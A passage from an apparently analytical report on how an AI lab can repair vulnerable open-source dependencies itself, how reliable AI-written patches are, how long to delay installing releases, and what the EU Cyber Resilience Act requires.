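Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed every version of the package as vulnerable after the CVE entry appeared. The lab can avoid the delays in the last two rows by following the project's releases directly and building the library itself, but it can't make the maintainers finish their review before 20 August. In a May message on Openwall, Demi Marie Obenour complained that users can no longer wait for a release and have to look through individual code changes, which is a lot of work for a team with thousands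 of dependencies.

Some cohttp users had to change their own code as well as install the release. The announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, told developers to add a new safety function if their servers use the requested path to decide who may see a page. The maintainers had not turned the function on for everyone because existing programs might rely on the old behaviour.

For a lab that installs releases within a day, the delay that matters most is therefore the one between a public fix and the first release that contains it. That delay is longer than the lab's own, and the maintainers control it. A missing backport is worse, because the maintainers may never release a fix for the version the lab runs. A leak during an embargo can expose the lab before a public fix exists.

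The lab would gain little by cutting its own part of the delay from a day to an hour, and it would take on some risk. Datadog found that half of organisations use some libraries within a day of release, which leaves them open to hijacked packages such as the malicious Axios release. If the lab waited one more day before installing any new release, its exposure to the cohttp flaw would grow from seven days to eight.

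## 2026: repairing a dependency without waiting for its maintainers

The cohttp fix was released on 20 August but had been public since 14 August. Engineers at a lab that used cohttp could have copied it into their own build on the afternoon of the 14th. If they had heard about the flaw before then, they could have asked a model to write a fix.

A frontier lab can repair most flaws in open-source code without waiting for the maintainers. It has the source, engineers who can read it and models that can draft a patch in minutes, and it needs nobody's permission. This is the best argument against calling these flaws "unfixable", and it is close to decisive for one serious flaw in software that the lab builds itself. But each repair creates further work, and the lab can't patch every copy of the code.

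### What a lab can do on its own

Switching off the vulnerable feature is usually the quickest fix. An engineer checks that nothing important needs the feature, turns it off in the settings and restarts the program, perhaps within an hour. Some security teams did this with Log4j by deleting the file that contained the JNDI lookup. Afterwards, somebody only has to make sure that an update doesn't bring the feature back. Switching the feature off doesn't work if the lab needs it, or if the flaw is in code that every user runs, such as redis-py's connection handling.

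Isolation leaves the flaw in place but limits what an attacker can do with it. An engineer can put a Ray cluster behind a firewall in minutes, but the firewall doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the network. Isolating a program that opens untrusted files can take weeks, because engineers have to move it into a container or virtual machine with no passwords or network access, and then find a way to pass files in and results out. This may also slow the program down.

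A private patch repairs the flaw itself. Engineers change the source code of the version they run, test it, and build a package with its own version number, such as 4.2.0-lab1. They then put the package in the lab's internal registry and configure every build to use it, including builds where the library is a transitive dependency. If a fix is already public, this may take an afternoon. Projects that have copied the flawed code into their own files, as in the ShadowMQ case, need separate patches.

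If the maintainers have left or won't accept a change, the lab can keep a fork. The lab copies the whole project, sets up its own tests and releases, and decides which upstream changes to take. Copying takes minutes, but the rest can take weeks, and the lab has to maintain the fork for as long as it uses it. Forks also get less outside attention. For example, Anthropic typically excludes them from its free scanning service unless they differ substantially from the original and qualify in their own right.

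The lab can also replace the component. Its engineers have to choose an alternative, rewrite the code that calls the old component, and sometimes convert stored data. Meta took about a month to replace pickle in Llama Stack, and replacing a database would take much longer. The new component will also have flaws, and the lab may have to wait for its maintainers to fix them.

Removing a dependency works best when the lab uses only a small part of it. Engineers or a model write their own versions of the few functions the lab needs, then delete the dependency. This can take a day for a small library but is unrealistic for the Linux kernel. The lab can then repair the replacement code on its own schedule, but outside researchers won't be looking for flaws in that code.

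Few of these options help with copies inside a vendor's product, because the lab usually can't rebuild it. The lab can restrict what the product can reach, switch off a feature if the vendor provides a setting, or stop using the product. With a cloud service, the lab may not know which version of a library the provider runs.

### Five months with a private patch

Suppose that a library publishes a release on the first of every month. On 10 January a lab finds a serious flaw in it. Two days later the lab has installed a private patch and sent a copy to the maintainers, who are busy and don't publish a fix until June. The hours below are invented:

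| Date | What the lab's engineers do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 January | Write, test and install the patch | 20 |
| 1 February | Apply the patch to the new release and rerun the tests | 4 |
| 1 March | The same | 4 |
| 1 April | Rewrite the patch, because the maintainers have reorganised the code around it, and test it again | 14 |
| 1 May | Apply the rewritten patch and rerun the tests | 4 |
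| 1 June | Check that the official fix, which works differently, closes the hole, then remove the private patch | 6 |
| Total | | 52 |

The lab fixes the flaw 140 days before the official release and does more than half of its work after the first installation. It could save 26 hours by skipping the releases from February to May, but it would miss their other fixes.

If an engineer starts a new project from the official package, the flaw comes back without warning. A scanner that checks only version numbers may also keep reporting the patched library as vulnerable, so somebody has to record an exception. If nobody deletes that exception later, it may hide a real problem.

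A lab can easily afford one such patch. The best available guide to how many it might need is Anthropic's dashboard, which implies that 4,458 reported flaws had no known official patch in November 2026. If a tenth of them were in software that a lab runs, and each patch took four hours a month to maintain, the lab would need about 11 full-time engineers. A frontier lab could pay for that, and many of the flaws are probably too minor to need a private patch. The larger obstacle is that only Anthropic has the full list of flaws.

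### How reliable are AI-written patches?

Models could do much of this work if their patches were dependable. The most discouraging evidence comes from researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager. They named their study FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". As 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, they tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, using various prompts and set-ups. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, and sorted the rest:

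| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%, but the rate of clean fixes was 31% when the prompts contained only correct information. It fell to 15% when the prompts included deliberate mistakes about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it.

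More than a third of the working patches in the first two rows were fragile because they blocked the route that the known attack used but left the dangerous operation in place. In the Spring AI library, for instance, the flaw let a user's text reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text, when the proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted version. An attacker who found a different way to write the text might still get it to run as code.

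The test was hard. All six flaws needed changes in several places. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that they chose severe flaws less than two months old so that the models would not remember the answers from training. They also used default settings and cost limits, and 1Password later acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have held the models back. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The figures probably understate what a lab could achieve in December 2026, especially on small flaws, but a lab would most want its own patch for urgent and complicated flaws.

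A group at Georgia Tech got better results on a broader set of problems. In February 2026 it tested ten combinations of models and coding tools on 63 crashes caused by flaws planted in open-source projects for a US government contest. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination correctly fixed about 45 (71%) and the weakest about 36. An older Claude model had fixed 33 on the same set in 2025.

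The group was most concerned about patches that looked right but were wrong. Each tool had three attempts, and an automatic check tested whether its patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. Even with the best combination, about a fifth of the patches passed every check and were still wrong. Reviewers found 145 such patches across all ten combinations. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, followed by hiding the symptom without repairing the cause. On a variant of the Log4j flaw, many tools allowed JNDI lookups over certain protocols when they should have disabled the lookups entirely.

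People make these mistakes too. Log4j's first fix was incomplete, and redis-py's maintainers needed three attempts. But someone who has worked on a project for years is more likely to know which behaviour its users rely on. Passing every test doesn't show whether a patch has broken something the tests don't cover.

A lab can accept some patches that a maintainer couldn't. If a patch fixes the vulnerability but rejects an unusual kind of input that the lab never uses, it may be good enough for a few months. By that standard, up to 46% of the FLAWED patches could have served as stopgaps, though the fragile ones would need closer review. The maintainers would still have good reason to refuse such a patch, and the lab would have to maintain it until the maintainers wrote a better one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) similarly found that many AI-written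 fixes for ordinary bugs passed the automatic tests but were not good enough to merge, as judged by maintainers who weren't told who had written them.

Generating more candidate patches is cheap. An attempt in the FLAWED study cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so at the average success rate, a clean fix would cost roughly $8 to $11. That estimate excludes the cost of working out which patch is clean. Team Atlanta had some success asking a model to choose among patches from several agents. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and adding more did not reliably help. In its response to 1Password, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the code, not just reading it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

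### Patches that maintainers accepted

Maintainers have accepted hundreds of fixes from programmes that combine AI with expert review. In June 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI began Patch the Planet, in which engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws and then write or check the fixes themselves. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers proposed 64 changes to 19 public projects, including curl and Python, and maintainers merged 37. The changes included new tests and features as well as security fixes, so the 37 merged changes may not all be security fixes.

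Trail of Bits' *Issues found* gives a later running total for 70 projects. Of the 2,036 potential bugs reported, 466 had a fix merged upstream and another 213 had a fix awaiting a decision. About 23% therefore had merged fixes, nearly twice the 12% of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by November. The difference may be partly because the 70 projects had applied to take part.

It is less clear how often maintainers accept an AI's own patch as written. Curl's maintainers usually had to write their own fixes for what Anthropic's OSS Scanner found. GitHub and Microsoft's pilot used an earlier security model than MAI Cyber 2, which Microsoft has announced, according to 商傳媒. In that pilot, people checked each flaw and worked out a solution before the maintainers saw it. These programmes therefore don't contradict FLAWED, which tested what models produce before an expert steps in.

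Maintainers sometimes fix flaws so quickly that a lab would gain almost nothing by writing its own patch. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, and the library's maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Trail of Bits also found that a project's own security documentation greatly reduced false alarms from AI tools, because it described what the project was meant to protect against. This documentation would probably also help a lab's model write a patch that the maintainers accept.

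### Whether to install a release at once

When an official fix arrives, the lab still has to decide how soon to install it. Installing every release immediately would have brought in the malicious versions of Axios and TanStack. Many companies now use a release-age delay, or cooldown, which makes the installer ignore new versions until they have been public for a set time.

The evidence for a delay is fairly good. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites engineer William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

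Delays have also become much easier to use. The main JavaScript installers added them between September 2025 and February 2026, and the three major Python installers now have them too. Nesbitt found no discussion of the idea for Maven or Gradle, the usual build tools for Java. A lab that uses several languages has to either filter packages in its internal registry or set the delay separately in each tool, and the tools use at least 14 different names for the setting.

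Delaying the installation of new releases does not help if the attacker doesn't need a new release. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* treats the attack on the Trivy scanner as a different kind of problem because the attackers overwrote existing versions. Some tools also measure a release's age badly. For components of GitHub Actions, the update tool Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day delay. A week's delay would not have stopped the xz back door either.

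insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, doubts that delays work and points out that users wait longer for ordinary bug fixes and security patches. There is also a worry that if everyone waits, nobody will notice the malicious release. That seems only partly right. Outside researchers found the TanStack packages within half an hour, and they can examine a release without depending on it. But it was people who had already installed LiteLLM who reported its crashes.

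A rough calculation shows how the two risks compare. Let d be the delay in days, H(d) the yearly chance of installing a hijacked release, n the number of serious fixes the lab needs each year, p the chance per day that an attacker uses one of those flaws against it, and C the cost of a break-in:

expected yearly loss = H(d) × C + n × p × d × C

Suppose a break-in does 100 units of damage, whether it comes through an unfixed flaw or a hijacked release. The lab needs 40 serious fixes a year, and each flaw has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being successfully attacked for every day its fix is delayed. Each day of delay therefore adds two units of expected damage a year. Without a delay, the lab has a 50% chance of installing a hijacked release each year. A one-day delay reduces this to 20%, and a one-week delay to 10%. The 10% comes from applying Woodruff's eight out of ten to the 50%, and the other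 assumptions are invented.

| Policy | Loss from hijacks | Loss from known flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait one day | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Wait seven days | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Wait 30 days | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Wait seven days, but install checked security fixes at once | 12 | 0 | 12 |

On these numbers, some delay is clearly better than none, but slightly different numbers could reverse the choice between a day and a week. The last row uses an assumed 2% chance per year that a hijacked release gets through the fast route.

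The average also obscures the most important cases. Most flaws attract few attacks, but a flaw like Log4Shell might carry a 10% chance of a break-in each day. Waiting a week to fix it would mean an expected loss of about 52 units, more than the loss from a year of hijacks with no delay. The fast route may only need to handle a few fixes a year, but it has to handle those quickly.

Dependabot waits three days before proposing an ordinary update but proposes security updates immediately. However, a tool can make this exception only if the release has been identified as fixing a flaw. Cohttp's CVE entry appeared nine days after the fixed release, so with a seven-day delay, an exception triggered by that entry would have come two days after the delay ended.

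Installing a fix quickly requires its own checks, since attackers know that people hurry to install fixes. The accounts that pushed Debian to adopt xz 5.6.1 cited error reports as a reason to hurry. An engineer can look for evidence of the flaw outside the release, compare the package with the public code, and install it first on a machine with no valuable credentials. Even after the official release is out, the engineer can instead apply only the fix as a private patch and leave the rest of the release for later. The fix is usually a small part of the release, so there is far less to check.

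Labs have published little about how they repair dependencies without waiting for maintainers. Neither OpenAI's account of its new package settings nor Anthropic's description of its automatic approvals explains how the company treats urgent fixes or how many private patches it maintains, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs make much use of this freedom.

### What the EU requires, and of whom

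A lab can usually keep a patch private, because most open-source licences don't require a company to publish changes to software it only runs internally. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will change this for some products. Article 13(6), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*, requires manufacturers that find a flaw in a component of their product to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, deal with the flaw in their own product, and share the code of any fix they have written.

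Those duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. From then on, a manufacturer won't be able to excuse an unrepaired product by saying that a volunteer maintainer didn't respond. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) suggest disabling the affected function, switching to another component or writing a patch, as a lab might do today. The manufacturer does not have to patch every flaw. If a router contains a vulnerable library but never calls the faulty code, it may be enough to document the problem and remove the library in the next regular release.

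Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting in their products, and about severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. For an exploited flaw, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they don't replace a message to the maintainers. A manufacturer has to notify the authorities about a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

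The Act covers products on the EU market, including those of foreign companies, but not everything a lab runs. This is how it treats the main kinds of software, based on the FAQs, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*:

| Software | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An app that customers install on a computer or phone | Yes |
| Remote software that the app needs for one of its functions | Yes, if the app's manufacturer is responsible for developing it |
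| A service that customers use only through a browser | Generally not |
| Internal build systems and tools made for a company's own use | Generally not |
| A free library that a volunteer publishes without a commercial purpose | No |

ChatGPT's desktop app would therefore probably be covered, along with at least some of the server software it needs, but a cluster used only for training probably would not. The details may change, because the Commission's July 2026 guidance isn't legally binding and only the courts can settle what the Act means. The Act gives lighter duties to stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects without selling them. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

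The sharing rule could bring maintainers more useful patches but also more email, since thousands of companies may ship the same library. To limit this, the guidance exempts a manufacturer from reporting a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainers already know, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer has stopped depending on the original project for its updates and patches. A company with a fully independent fork could therefore find a flaw that also exists in the original project and have no duty under this rule to report it.

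The Act doesn't oblige maintainers to accept a patch, so a lab that shares one may still have to maintain its own copy for months. A lab may benefit more as a customer. From December 2027, companies that sell software in the EU will have to deal with flaws in the libraries inside their products, which a lab can rarely patch itself. They will also have to release security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. These rules don't apply to cloud services that aren't part of a covered product, so a lab that depends on one will still have to rely on its contract with the provider.
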